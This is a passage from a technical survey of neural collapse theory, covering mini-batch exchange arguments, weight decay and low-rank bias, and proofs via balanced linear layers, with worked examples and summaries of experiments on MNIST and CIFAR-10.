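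The usual measure of NC1, trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, does not capture this spread. The pseudoinverse Σ_B† ignores every direction perpendicular to the centred class means, and the kernel is perpendicular to them once NC3 holds, so the measure is exactly zero in the example. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, instead divide the trace of Σ_W by the trace of Σ_B, which gives 0.89 for the example. Rangamani and Banburski's short argument is therefore sound for the usual measure but not for the literal claim that all features of a class coincide. A fall in the usual measure cannot show whether this spread has disappeared in a real network.

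In the unconstrained features model, the penalty on the features rules out any component in the kernel of the last-layer weights, because such a component adds to the penalty without improving any score. A real network has no such direct penalty, and the last-layer equation does not limit the component that the lower layers put there. Xu and colleagues rule it out by requiring the gradient to vanish on every mini-batch, and Jacot and colleagues do so by adding balanced linear layers at the top of the network.

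By contrast, the conclusion of the two-class version of the theorem by Xu and colleagues is too strong. With mini-batches of one example, the features of the two classes are supposed to be opposite vectors. Features that come straight from a ReLU are never negative, so they can be opposite only if both are zero.

### Unequal classes and unequal errors

Both theorems assume that every class has the same number of examples. Taking the inner product of the last-layer equation with w_j shows how much depends on this:

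λ⟨w_c, w_j⟩ = average over all examples of r_c(x) f_j(x),

where f_j is the score of class j. Suppose three classes have 100, 100 and 400 examples, and the outputs are perfectly symmetric. The vectors of the two small classes are then at 90 degrees to each other, and each is at 135 degrees to the vector of the large class, which is 1.4 times as long. Without balance, even exact symmetric quasi-interpolation does not produce a simplex ETF. Jacot and colleagues cite several works that extend neural collapse to unequal classes, mostly with free features.

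By the same formula, the result is sensitive to small departures from symmetry. Suppose the classes are again equal in size, but the correct-class scores are 0.98, 0.98 and 0.92, with the wrong scores in proportion. These scores differ by only 6%, but the third class's residual is four times as large as the others. Because the averages depend on the residuals, the third class now acts almost like a class with four times as many examples. The angles are about 92, 134 and 134 degrees instead of 120.

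Reducing λ does not necessarily help. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with two inputs, the ratio of the two errors stays near four however small λ is. The proof therefore needs the differences between the residuals to be small compared with ε, and nearly equal outputs do not guarantee this.

Jacot and colleagues observe that quasi-interpolation holds only approximately in practice and that the theory therefore needs a perturbation analysis to bound how far the geometry can stray as a result. Rangamani and Banburski also named such bounds as future work. The example suggests that useful bounds would have to control the ratio between residuals, which experiments on margins do not usually report.

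### Can the symmetry be derived?

The multiclass lemma extends the two-class argument about the reduced loss. Let ẽ be the centred label of an example and f_V(x) the vector of outputs of the normalised network. Redefine μ as the average of ⟨f_V(x), ẽ⟩ and M as the average of ‖f_V(x)‖². The loss is then (M + λ)ρ² − 2ρμ + C/(C−1), and at the best ρ it equals

C/(C−1) − μ²/(M + λ).

Xu and colleagues argue that the network can attain any output up to some maximum length, so the loss is smallest when all outputs are proportional to their labels. They move briefly from the formula to this conclusion, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality supplies the missing step. Since each label has squared length C/(C−1), μ² is at most M · C/(C−1), and equality requires every output to be the same multiple of its label. For such outputs, the loss falls as M grows. If no output can be longer than B, the best network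 gives every example an output of length B in the direction of its label.

The theorem's algebra requires outputs to be the same multiple of their labels for all examples. The published definition of symmetric quasi-interpolation requires only that each output be proportional to its label, which would allow scores of 0.9 on one cat and 0.5 on another. The lemma establishes a common multiple only if every example can reach length B at the same time.

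As in the two-class case, shared weights may make this impossible, and for some data they certainly do. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous in its input as well as its weights, so halving an input halves the output. If a training set contains an image and a copy with all pixel values halved, the copy's scores are half the original's, regardless of the number of weights or their values. Xu and colleagues scale their inputs to length at most 1, which allows such pairs. Rescaling every input to length exactly 1 would remove this particular obstacle.

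Shallow networks are another reason for doubt. In the two-layer networks that Min and colleagues studied with exponential-type losses, the features of a class collapse only onto a line, so the scores within a class differ. The square loss favours equal scores more strongly, but a single hidden layer may not have the capacity to produce them.

The lemma also depends on training reaching a global minimum. It is stated for a network "trained to convergence", but its proof compares values of the loss and so describes only the global minimum, whereas training can also stop at a saddle or a poor local minimum. Xu and colleagues assume that an overparameterised network converges to a global minimum given suitable data, parameters and initialisation. This is a reasonable modelling assumption, but the proof depends on it, and a remark after the published theorem still refers to the symmetry property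 as an assumption.

### The objection to the penalty

Jacot and colleagues call symmetric quasi-interpolation a strong assumption in both papers and point out that Rangamani and Banburski do not prove it. They also object that the argument of Xu and colleagues needs a regulariser different from the one used in practice, and interpolating networks of a given norm, whose existence is an open question. The second requirement is the assumption that all examples can reach length B together. Such a network would fit every label exactly at the smallest possible scale, and nobody has shown that one exists for general data.

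The two penalties differ greatly. For a network with six layers and ρ = 500, the model's penalty is proportional to ρ² = 250,000. Ordinary weight decay adds up the squared norms of the six layers. For a given product ρ, this sum is smallest when all layers have the same norm, here 500^(1/6), or about 2.8, which gives 6 · 500^(1/3), or about 48. Doubling ρ would quadruple the model's penalty but raise this minimum by only 26%.

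With all margins at 0.002 and λ = 0.001, the gap between outputs and labels is 99.6% in the model, but about λ · 500^(1/3), or 0.8%, with ordinary weight decay and equal layer norms. The formula ε = λ/(μ² + λ) is therefore a poor guide to networks whose layers can all grow.

This objection weakens the formula more than the geometry. For fixed weight directions, both penalties increase with ρ, so both favour a larger mean margin and a smaller spread. The derivation of NC2 and NC3 uses only the last-layer penalty, which has the ordinary form in both theorems. The open question of whether symmetric interpolators exist is more serious, because the theorems apply only if they do.

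The MIT group's case for the model starts from the network they train. If weight normalisation holds the five lower layers at norm 1, the sum of squared norms is ρ² + 5. The constant has no effect on training, so λρ² is ordinary weight decay in such a network. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues froze the scales of the lower layers and penalised only the norm of the top layer. They also argue that batch normalisation shares the property of weight normalisation that matters, because both make a unit's response independent of the scale of its weights. Since their model keeps the data and the lower layers, it can at least be used to ask which features a trained network can reach.

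They also measured collapse directly in a weight-normalised network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 for 750 epochs, with λ = 0.0005. The measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 behaved much as in the experiments of Papyan and colleagues. But two classes of equal size are a weak test of NC2. The global mean lies halfway between the two class means, so the centred means have equal length and cosine −1 even before training. NC2 could have failed only for the classifier vectors. Testing whether the angles between class means are equal requires at least three classes.

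## What mini-batches add: feature collapse, low rank and persistent noise

With the full gradient, the last-layer equation involves only the class means, so features within a class can still differ by vectors that the classifier maps to zero. Xu and colleagues rule out these differences by counting a point as converged only if the gradient vanishes on every mini-batch that contains b examples from each class.

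### Exchanging one example for another

On a single batch, the last-layer equation reads

λ w_c = average over the batch of r_c(x) h(x),

where r_c(x) is again the label of class c minus its score. Replace one cat image x in the batch with another cat image x′. The left-hand side stays the same, and so do all the other terms on the right, so

r_c(x) h(x) = r_c(x′) h(x′).

Under symmetric quasi-interpolation, both residuals for the cat class equal ε. Weight decay keeps ε above zero, so we can divide by it, which gives h(x) = h(x′). The exchange works for any two examples in the same class, which proves NC1.

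In the three-class example of the kernel gap, half the features of each class lay 0.04 above the class mean in every coordinate and half lay 0.04 below. The full-batch gradient is zero at this point. With batches of one example per class, replacing an upper example with a lower one changes the batch average by 0.1 · 0.08/3, or about 0.0027, in every coordinate. This is almost as large as the largest entry of the weight-decay term λw₁ = (0.003, −0.0015, −0.0015). Some batches therefore move the classifier, so the point is not an equilibrium of SGD.

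The exchange is possible only if a batch leaves out some examples of the class. Xu and colleagues therefore write that "SGD is a necessary requirement in our proof of NC1". Collapse itself does not require SGD, since the unconstrained features model collapses under the full gradient. The argument also shows only where SGD could come to rest, not that SGD pulls the features of a class together.

### Why the lower layers cannot come to rest

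The same exchange has much stronger consequences in the lower layers, because the gradient from a single example has rank one. For a given input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and small changes to the weights do not switch it. The network's output is then f(V; x) = aᵀV_k b, where b is the input to layer k and a measures how strongly the output responds to each unit of that layer. The gradient with respect to V_k is abᵀ, whose rows are all multiples of b. In the small network used earlier, the gradient with respect to W₁ had rows (2, 2) and (−1, −1), which is the column (2, −1) times the row (1, 1).

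Now take two classes and a single output, and suppose that the gradient vanishes on every batch of a given size, whatever its mix of classes. Exchanging example i for example j gives

(1 − ρm_i)(∂m_i/∂V_k − m_i V_k) = (1 − ρm_j)(∂m_j/∂V_k − m_j V_k).

Moving the V_k terms to one side shows that a scalar multiple of V_k equals a combination of two rank-one matrices. If the scalar is nonzero, V_k has rank at most two. If it is zero for every pair of examples, Xu and colleagues show that V_k has rank one. They conclude in their lemma that every weight matrix has rank at most two.

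In fact, the same premises imply that V_k has rank one. The exchanged terms are all equal and sum to zero over a batch, so each is zero. Weight decay keeps the factor 1 − ρm_n away from zero for at least one example n, and for that example V_k = (∂m_n/∂V_k)/m_n.

The equation for ρ must also hold on every batch, so (1 − ρm_n)m_n = λρ for each example. The outputs ρm_n can then take only two values, which add up to 1. If all outputs are above ½, an equilibrium on every batch implies the equal margins that Xu and colleagues derive separately.

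No realistic training set allows such an equilibrium. In the first layer, the incoming signal b is the input itself, so at equilibrium the rows of V₁ must be multiples of x_n for every n. This requires all training inputs to lie on one line through the origin. Galanti and Poggio (2022), in *SGD Noise and Implicit Low-Rank Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a general version for ordinary weight decay and any differentiable loss. If λ is positive and the batches are smaller than the training set, a ReLU network with one output can be at equilibrium on every batch only if it outputs zero everywhere or the inputs are collinear.

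### Why the batches have to be balanced

For more than two classes, the rank-one result would contradict neural collapse. A simplex ETF of C vectors spans C − 1 dimensions, so under neural collapse a classifier for ten classes must have rank nine. But if any example can replace any other, all gradients at equilibrium are the same rank-one matrix, and every W_k equals that matrix up to scale.

Class-balanced batches avoid the contradiction because they allow exchanges only within a class. Let G_c be the gradient of the loss from one example of class c. It has rank one even when the network has many outputs. The exchange shows that G_c is the same for all examples of the class, and equilibrium then requires

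λ W_k = −(1/C) Σ_c G_c.

This is a sum of C rank-one matrices, so W_k can have rank up to C. In the last layer, the classifier vectors also sum to zero, which lowers the limit to C − 1, the rank of a simplex ETF. With weight normalisation, the multiplier replaces λ, and it has the same value on every batch when the outputs are symmetric.

Ordinary training draws batches at random. A batch of 128 images from ten equally large classes contains 12.8 images of a given class on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. Even with balanced batches, a complete equilibrium is unrealistic. In a fully connected first layer, G_c is a column vector times the input, so it would require all cat images to be multiples of one another.

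### What this means for the theorem

Xu and colleagues conclude that SGD with weight decay never converges to a single set of weights. The margins become nearly but not exactly equal, so NC1 holds only approximately. In a follow-up memo, *SGD vs GD*, Xu, Galanti and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that neural collapse in its strict form does not occur.

Their theorem on neural collapse assumes only that the last layer has converged. But exact equilibrium on every batch requires exactly fixed features, and the features come from lower layers, whose weights keep changing, so the theorem describes a state that training does not reach.

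An approximate version is easy to derive for the last layer. Suppose the outputs are symmetric and no batch gradient for w_c is longer than g. Replacing one example in a batch of B with another then shows that the two examples' features are at most 2Bg/ε apart. With B = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 2,000g, so the batch gradients must be tiny for the bound to constrain the features much. The theorem of Xu and colleagues does not include this estimate.

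Lowering the learning rate during training doesn't repair the proof. The weights can then converge to a point where the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual batches can still differ there, so the exchange argument no longer applies. The mini-batch proof therefore covers neither decaying learning rates nor constant ones, under which the weights keep moving.

### Where the noise comes from

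A linear classifier trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, ½), both with label +1, shows why weight decay keeps SGD moving. Let λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, and let the batches alternate between the two examples. A step on (1, 0) moves the first weight towards 1. A step on (0, ½) gives that weight no gradient from the data, so weight decay alone shrinks it by 0.2%. The weight ends up alternating between 0.9823 and 0.9804 forever. Without weight decay, the classifier fits both labels exactly and the weights stop changing. A smaller learning rate makes the swings smaller.

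This example involves no randomness. Xu and colleagues also found persistent fluctuations in follow-up experiments on linear regression, even though the batches came in a fixed order. They suggest "deterministic chaos" as a better description than noise. In a deep network, they explain the fluctuations by a conflict between having low rank and fitting the labels. The updates shrink if each V_k approaches a rank-one matrix, but a network with such matrices cannot fit its labels, and the large residuals make the updates grow again.

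Galanti and Poggio tested the prediction on networks with five hidden layers of 2,000 units. They trained the networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 2,000 epochs with batches of 128 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, using either the square loss or cross-entropy. They set weight decay to zero or to a value between 0.000001 and 0.001, and measured how far the weight matrices moved from one epoch to the next. With weight decay, either this distance stayed above a positive level or the weights shrank to zero. On CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the weights shrank to zero at the two largest weight decay values. Without weight decay, the distance was orders of magnitude smaller. In some runs, the weights kept moving after the loss and accuracy had settled.

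Cross-entropy should produce some noise even without weight decay, because its gradient never vanishes at finite scores. But in a large network that fits its data well, the gradient becomes tiny, a state that Galanti and Poggio call "almost convergence".

The follow-up memo by Xu and colleagues measures each layer of a network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the updates were small for λ = 0 and λ = 0.000001, and grew as λ increased from 0.00001 to 0.01. The two fully connected layers at the top moved less than the four convolutional layers and had lower rank. This is the most favourable evidence for the theorem, which requires near-equilibrium in the last layer.

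Xu and colleagues also tried to isolate the role of mini-batches by training on all 10,000 images at once. Their first run still misclassified about 20% of the training images and had widely spread margins. A second run, with a learning rate of 0.05 and 5,000 epochs, brought the error below 1%, and the margins varied much less with λ. This agrees with the prediction that the noise disappears with full batches. But the spread of margins across examples is an indirect measure of noise, because weight decay can leave margins unequal even when the weights have stopped changing.

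### How SGD and weight decay limit the rank

Weights that keep moving can still have low rank. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, prove this without assuming convergence. With the penalty λ‖W‖², one step of SGD is

W ← (1 − 2ηλ)W − η · (batch gradient of the loss).

After n steps, the weights consist of an old part, which weight decay has multiplied by (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ, and a sum of n batch gradients. In a fully connected layer, a gradient averaged over B examples has rank at most B, so the sum has rank at most nB. Choosing n large enough to make the old part negligible gives the theorem. Late in training, W/‖W‖ lies within δ of a matrix whose rank is at most

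B log(2/δ) / (2ηλ).

For a convolutional layer, the bound also includes a factor for the number of image patches the filter visits. The only assumption about training is that the relative change in the norm of W between steps tends to zero, which Galanti and colleagues checked in several networks.

The bound does not depend on the width of the network, but it is informative only for very wide ones. Galanti and colleagues give the example of a network of width 10,000, trained on CIFAR-10 with B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. For δ = 0.3, the bound is about 7,100, below the network's width. With more typical settings, B = 128, η = 0.1 and 2λ = 0.0005, the bound for δ = 0.1 is about 7.7 million, far more than the rank any layer could have. In their follow-up, Xu and colleagues call a related, earlier bound by Galanti and Poggio "quite loose" in most practical cases.

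The formula nevertheless predicts that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lower the rank. Galanti and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using cross-entropy and SGD without momentum for 500 epochs. They divided each weight matrix by its largest singular value and counted the singular values above 0.001.

| What they varied | What they held fixed | Effect on the average rank |
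|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | λ = 0.0005 | Lower rank at higher rates |
| Weight decay | η = 1.5 | Lower rank with stronger decay |
| Batch size | η = 0.001 and λ = 0.006; η = 0.005 and λ = 0.006; η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0004 | Lower rank with smaller batches |

The same tendencies appeared in fully connected networks, VGG-16 and a small vision transformer. Without weight decay (λ = 0), batch size had little effect on the rank. The published version of the paper, *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), therefore describes weight decay as essential for the low-rank bias.

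The role of the batch size is harder to interpret. Galanti and colleagues plotted the singular values and found a group of large ones and a group of small ones. The number in each group hardly depended on the batch size, but smaller batches made the large values larger and the small ones smaller. The measured rank therefore depends partly on the threshold used to count singular values.

Smaller batches also mean more steps per epoch, and weight decay acts at every step. Suppose it removes 0.005% of each weight per step. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a weight direction that the data do not use then shrinks by 2% per epoch with batches of 128, but by 46% with batches of 4. Experiments with a fixed number of epochs cannot separate this effect from the low rank of each batch gradient.

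Xu and colleagues analysed the effect for linear regression in their follow-up. The gradient of the loss has no component perpendicular to all inputs, so only weight decay changes that part of W, multiplying it by 1 − 2ηλ at each step. With N examples and batches of one, that part shrinks about N times as fast per epoch as with the full gradient. In a test with six examples, the measured ratio was 5.8. Both methods lead to the same solution. In this setting, the low rank comes from weight decay erasing the random starting weights, and mini-batches only speed this up. Xu and colleagues think the same mechanism explains the low rank of deep networks, but they don't prove it.

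### Low rank without mini-batches

Other work obtains low rank from weight decay and the full gradient. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2025) studies the stationary points of gradient descent with an L2 penalty. At these points, each layer's weights are proportional to the gradient of the loss, and the norms of the layers are related, as they are for gradient flow.

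Deep linear networks show how low rank can arise this way. Take a network with one output. The vector a, which describes how the output responds to layer k, is then the same for every example. The stationary equation becomes

λ W_k = average of r(x) a b(x)ᵀ = a · (average of r(x) b(x))ᵀ,

so W_k has rank one even though the average covers the whole training set. In a ReLU network, a depends on which neurons each example activates, so the sum no longer reduces to one product. For nonlinear networks, Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori prove a weaker result about the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. A matrix has low stable rank if a few directions dominate, even when its exact rank is high.

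Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori also use the effect to merge networks. Adding the weight matrices of two networks trained on datasets with nearly orthogonal inputs gives one network that performs well on both datasets. They demonstrate this for shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks. Merging works because weight decay removes the parts of each network's weights that its own data do not use, which would otherwise interfere with the other network.

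In *Neural Rank Collapse*, Zangrando and colleagues start from the same proportionality between weights and gradient. They object that the result of Galanti and colleagues becomes trivial when the batch size is comparable to the number of parameters. With the full gradient, collapse can itself limit the rank. If all examples of a class give layer k the same input, the average gradient is a sum of C rank-one matrices, one for each class, so W_k has rank at most C. Collapse in one layer therefore implies low rank in the weights above it, even without mini-batches.

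### When low rank competes with collapse

Low rank and neural collapse are compatible as long as the rank does not fall below C − 1. With several layers above the features, a rank below C − 1 may be better. The standard setting for this question is the deep unconstrained features model, in which the scores are Z = W_L ⋯ W₁H and H contains the free features. For L = 1, this is the unconstrained features model without a bias.

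In 2024, Súkeník and colleagues, and separately Garrod and Keating, showed that with an L2 penalty on every factor, collapse stops being the global optimum once the model is deep enough. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) find the same for cross-entropy without the penalty. In that setting, by a theorem of Lyu and Li, gradient flow tends towards stationary points of a margin problem, so different arrangements can be compared by the margins they can reach with weights of the same size.

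If a matrix has rank r, Frobenius norm 1 and equal nonzero singular values, each of those values is 1/√r. Multiplying L + 1 such matrices with aligned singular directions gives singular values of r^(−(L+1)/2). With a lower rank, the singular values shrink less at each multiplication, but the classes are at smaller angles to one another.

The table compares three arrangements for ten classes with one example each, using the smallest gap between the correct score and any wrong score when every factor has norm 1.

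| L | Simplex ETF (rank 9) | Five pairs of opposite points (rank 5) | Regular decagon (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.0041 | 0.0089 | 0.0068 |
| 6 | 0.0005 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |

Collapse has the largest margin when L = 1, but Garrod and colleagues prove that it is not the global optimum when L = 2 and there are at least six classes, or when L is at least 3 and there are at least four. It remains a local optimum, so training can still end there. As L tends to infinity, the best arrangement puts the class means at the corners of a regular polygon. The polygon result covers only solutions in which the features of each class already coincide and have equal lengths, so NC1 still holds but the simplex ETF of NC2 does not. The polygon is a softmax code, the arrangement with the largest margin when the features have too few dimensions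 for a simplex ETF.

Depth also affects how training proceeds. Garrod and colleagues track the singular values a_i of the score matrix from a special starting point, when the number of classes is a power of two. While the a_i are small, each grows at a rate of about a_i^(2L/(L+1)). For L = 3 the exponent is 1.5, so a singular value four times as large as another grows twice as fast relative to its size. Small initial differences therefore widen, and the score matrix can approach low rank before the weights become large. For L = 1, the differences shrink instead.

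Large width counteracts this. With random starting weights, the scores of a very wide network first move almost exactly towards the simplex ETF, so the singular values start out nearly equal and there are only small differences between them to grow. Garrod and colleagues suggest this is one reason collapse is so common in practice even though depth works against it.

The MIT theorems avoid the conflict by assuming symmetric outputs, which equal the centred labels times 1 − ε and therefore have rank C − 1. Consecutive layers with no ReLU between them cannot produce such outputs if any of them has a lower rank. The square loss with a small λ therefore rules out the decagon, whereas cross-entropy allows any arrangement that separates the classes and lets the scores grow.

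Garrod and colleagues also tested real networks by training a ResNet-20, with fully connected ReLU layers on top, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With L = 1, the effective rank of the average class scores was close to nine, as collapse requires. The rank fell as they added layers, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With three layers, it generally rose again as the layers got wider.

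## Balanced layers: proofs for networks trained end to end

The mini-batch argument closes the kernel gap only at an equilibrium that training never reaches. Jacot and colleagues close it for networks that end in at least two linear layers, with no ReLU between them. Weight decay brings the weights of these layers into a relation called balancedness, which leaves the features with almost no component in the directions that the classifier ignores.

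### What balancedness is and why weight decay produces it

Let z be the vector that enters the second-to-last layer, so that the features are h = W_{L−1}z and the scores are f = W_L h. The two layers are balanced if

W_LᵀW_L = W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ.

Both sides are square matrices with one row and one column per feature. Each diagonal entry on the left is the squared norm of one feature's outgoing weights, and the matching entry on the right is the squared norm of its incoming weights. The off-diagonal entries are inner products between the weights of different features.

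Write S for the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W_L W_{L−1}. By the chain rule, the gradient for W_L is S W_{L−1}ᵀ and the gradient for W_{L−1} is W_LᵀS. Multiplying the first by W_Lᵀ from the left and the second by W_{L−1}ᵀ from the right gives the same matrix, W_LᵀS W_{L−1}ᵀ. Under gradient flow, the loss therefore changes both sides of the balance equation at the same rate, and only weight decay affects their difference D:

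D = W_LᵀW_L − W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ, dD/dt = −2λD.

This is the matrix version of the law for the layers' squared norms. With a ReLU between the layers, no single S works for all examples, and only the diagonal entries still satisfy the equation.

As with the squared norms, the squared gradients from finite steps leave an imbalance of order η/λ, so smaller learning rates give better balanced layers. Jacot and colleagues show that the balance is exact at a critical point of the full gradient with λ > 0. At such a point, λW_L = −S W_{L−1}ᵀ and λW_{L−1} = −W_LᵀS, so W_LᵀW_L and W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ both equal −W_LᵀS W_{L−1}ᵀ/λ.

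### How balance closes the kernel gap

Take a unit vector v that the classifier ignores, so that W_L v = 0. If the layers are balanced,

‖W_{L−1}ᵀv‖² = vᵀW_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀv = vᵀW_LᵀW_L v = 0.

The component of a feature vector along v is vᵀW_{L−1}z, which is therefore zero for every input. If the layers are only nearly balanced, and every eigenvalue of D is at most ε₂ in absolute value, the component is at most √ε₂ times the length of z.

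The last-layer equation puts no limit on this component, but the second linear layer confines the features to the span of the classifier vectors.

For example, let W_L = (2, 0), and let W_{L−1} have the rows (2, 0) and (0, ½). Two examples of the positive class have z = (¼, 1) and (¼, −1), and two of the negative class have z = (−¼, 1) and (−¼, −1). The features of the positive class are (½, ½) and (½, −½). Both features give a score of 1, but they are as far apart as the two class means. The imbalance D has one nonzero entry, −¼, in the second diagonal position.

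The classifier ignores the second feature, so the loss gives the second row of W_{L−1} no gradient and weight decay shrinks the row. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and no momentum, the row shrinks tenfold in about 46,000 steps, or 118 epochs of 390 steps. If z stays fixed, the features are then (½, 0.05) and (½, −0.05), and the imbalance has fallen a hundredfold. So has the ratio of the traces of Σ_W and Σ_B, which Jacot and colleagues use to measure NC1, from 1 to 0.01.

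Their first theorem turns this into a general bound. Let ε₁ be the square root of the total squared error over the training set, and let ε₂ bound the imbalance of every pair of consecutive linear layers. If the weights and the signals entering the top layers are bounded, then

trace(Σ_W)/trace(Σ_B) = O((ε₁ + √ε₂)²).

The proof splits each feature vector into three parts. The first is W_L⁺y, where W_L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_L and y is the label, so it is the same for all examples of a class. The second comes from the error in the scores and is at most of order ε₁. The third lies in the kernel of W_L and is at most of order √ε₂. Unlike the MIT proof, this one does not require the scores to be symmetric. For example, the errors on two images of cats may differ by a factor of ten, provided both are small.

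### Gradient descent reaches the conditions

In their second theorem, Jacot and colleagues prove that training meets these conditions. They train all layers by full-batch gradient descent on the square loss with ordinary weight decay, and their proof needs four further assumptions.

- The first layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, which means 50,000 units for CIFAR-10. From the second layer on, no layer is wider than the one before it.
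- The activation function is smooth, with a slope that always lies between a positive constant and 1. A smoothed leaky ReLU qualifies, but a plain ReLU does not, because its slope is zero for negative inputs.
- The initial weights satisfy an inequality, for example because the second layer starts small and the others start large. A common random initialisation (LeCun's) also satisfies it if the first layer is wide enough.
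- The learning rate and weight decay are small enough.

Training then has two phases. In the first, the weights stay near their starting point, where the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant times the loss (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality). The loss therefore falls exponentially, and this phase takes about log(1/λ)/η steps. In the second phase, the loss stays low while weight decay balances the linear layers, which takes about log(1/ε₂)/(λη) steps. The first three assumptions are used only to bring the loss down in the first phase, so another proof that gradient descent fits the data could replace them.

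The two phases explain why collapse continues long after a network has fitted its data. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the first phase takes 10 steps and the second 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, build on the theorem to prove that fitting the data and shrinking the spread within classes happen on separate time scales. They also trained a four-layer ReLU network on MNIST from initial weights eight times the usual size. The spread shrank well after the network had fitted the training set, and sooner with stronger weight decay. The network had no linear layer below its classifier and they trained it with AdamW, so the two time scales may extend beyond the theorem's setting.

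The constants in the theorem are far from practical values. For a network with three nonlinear and two linear layers, whose initial weights have a total norm of 1, the theorem requires a learning rate below about 10⁻¹³ · ε₂/‖X‖², where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the input matrix. The limit is lower for larger initial norms. The theorem establishes that weight decay and the full gradient can produce NC1 in a deep network with real inputs, but it cannot be used to predict when a particular run will collapse.

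### The angles between classes

NC1 does not determine the angles between the class means. At full NC1 the class means are the columns of W_L⁺, which are orthogonal and equally long only if W_L stretches all C directions by the same factor. In that case its condition number κ, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value, is 1, and the classifier vectors are parallel to the class means, which is NC3. Centring the orthogonal means then gives a simplex ETF, as in the unconstrained features model without a bias.

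Additional linear layers bring κ(W_L) closer to 1. Let A be the product of all the linear layers. With two balanced layers,

AAᵀ = W_L(W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ)W_Lᵀ = (W_L W_Lᵀ)²,

so the singular values of A are the squares of those of W_L. With L₂ balanced layers they are the L₂-th powers, and κ(W_L) = κ(A)^(1/L₂). If κ(A) is 16, then κ(W_L) is 4 with two linear layers, 2 with four and about 1.4 with eight. This works only if κ(A) does not itself grow quickly as layers are added, and Jacot and colleagues give two conditions that prevent such growth.

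One is that the network is at a global minimum of the penalised loss, with λ small. Suppose the nonlinear layers can output the labels exactly using weights of squared norm c. Making every linear layer an identity matrix then keeps the fit exact and adds C to the squared norm per layer. The penalised loss at a global minimum can't be higher than this network's, but it would be if the product A had very unequal singular values. This limits κ(A), and the limit does not depend on the number of linear layers.

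The bound on κ(W_L) is loose, however. For ten classes, it is at least 10^(5/L₂), whatever the data. This is 10 for five linear layers, and getting it down to 1.1 takes about 120 layers.

This result is consistent with the finding that collapse is not optimal in deep unconstrained features models, because it requires λ to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/L as the network gets deeper. With λ this small, the network nearly fits its one-hot labels, which have rank C, and this rules out solutions of lower rank.

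The second condition is stability under a large learning rate. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only where the curvature of the loss is below 2/η, and large learning rates often bring training to this boundary, the "edge of stability". For a network that nearly fits its labels, the curvature is about the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. Jacot and colleagues prove that this eigenvalue is at least a constant times the sum, over the linear layers, of the squared condition number of the product of all layers from that one upwards. If training is stable at a learning rate proportional to 1/L₂, the sum can be at most proportional to L₂, so the product from some layer in the lower half of the linear part upwards must be well-conditioned.

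Neither condition completes the proof for trained networks. The training theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. It also requires a learning rate that shrinks exponentially with depth, whereas the stability argument is useful only for rates of order 1/L₂. Jacot and colleagues hope that a more careful analysis will connect the theorem to the stability argument. So far, NC1 is the only property they have proved for the network that training produces.

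### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Jacot and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and a ResNet-20 with extra layers on CIFAR-10, using the square loss and learning rates of about 0.001. In one experiment they added three ReLU layers and three linear layers to the ResNet and trained it for 5,000 epochs with a weight decay of 0.001. The network showed neural collapse, and the class means became closer to orthogonal with each successive linear layer. A nine-layer network trained on MNIST behaved the same way.

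The imbalance of the linear layers fell exponentially, levelled off, and fell again when the learning rate dropped tenfold late in training. The formula for finite steps predicts this, since the remaining imbalance is proportional to the learning rate η.

They then varied the number of linear layers, from one to five on MNIST and from one to six on CIFAR-10. With more linear layers, the class means in the last layer became clearly closer to orthogonal, as the theory predicts. NC1 hardly changed across this range, which includes networks with a single linear layer, so collapse itself does not seem to need the second linear layer that the proof requires. Jacot and colleagues aim to remove this requirement in future work.

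One way to remove the need for linear layers would be to show that the upper ReLU layers of a deep network are almost linear. When Jacot and colleagues increased the number of nonlinear layers from 4 to 12, these layers became more balanced, and the ReLUs changed their signals less. But at least the last nonlinear layer always relied heavily on the ReLU. In a standard network, the last nonlinear layers are directly below the classifier, where the proof needs linearity.

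### Comparison with the homogeneous-network proof

The table compares these results with the MIT theorem for weight-normalised networks.

| | MIT theorem | Jacot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the training set | Symmetric quasi-interpolation, by a lemma about global minima | Small total error, proved for gradient descent |
| Top of the network | One linear layer | At least two linear layers |
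| Lower layers | ReLU, weight normalisation | Smooth activation, very wide first layer, no normalisation |
| What rules out spread in the kernel | Zero gradient on every class-balanced mini-batch | Balanced layers |
| Properties proved for the network that training produces | None | NC1 |

Full-batch gradient descent is enough for NC1 in these networks, so mini-batches and their noise are not necessary in general. Mini-batches may even make the layers less balanced. The identity behind the balance law holds for the gradient of any batch, but the squared gradients create imbalance at each step, and the persistent noise of SGD keeps them large.

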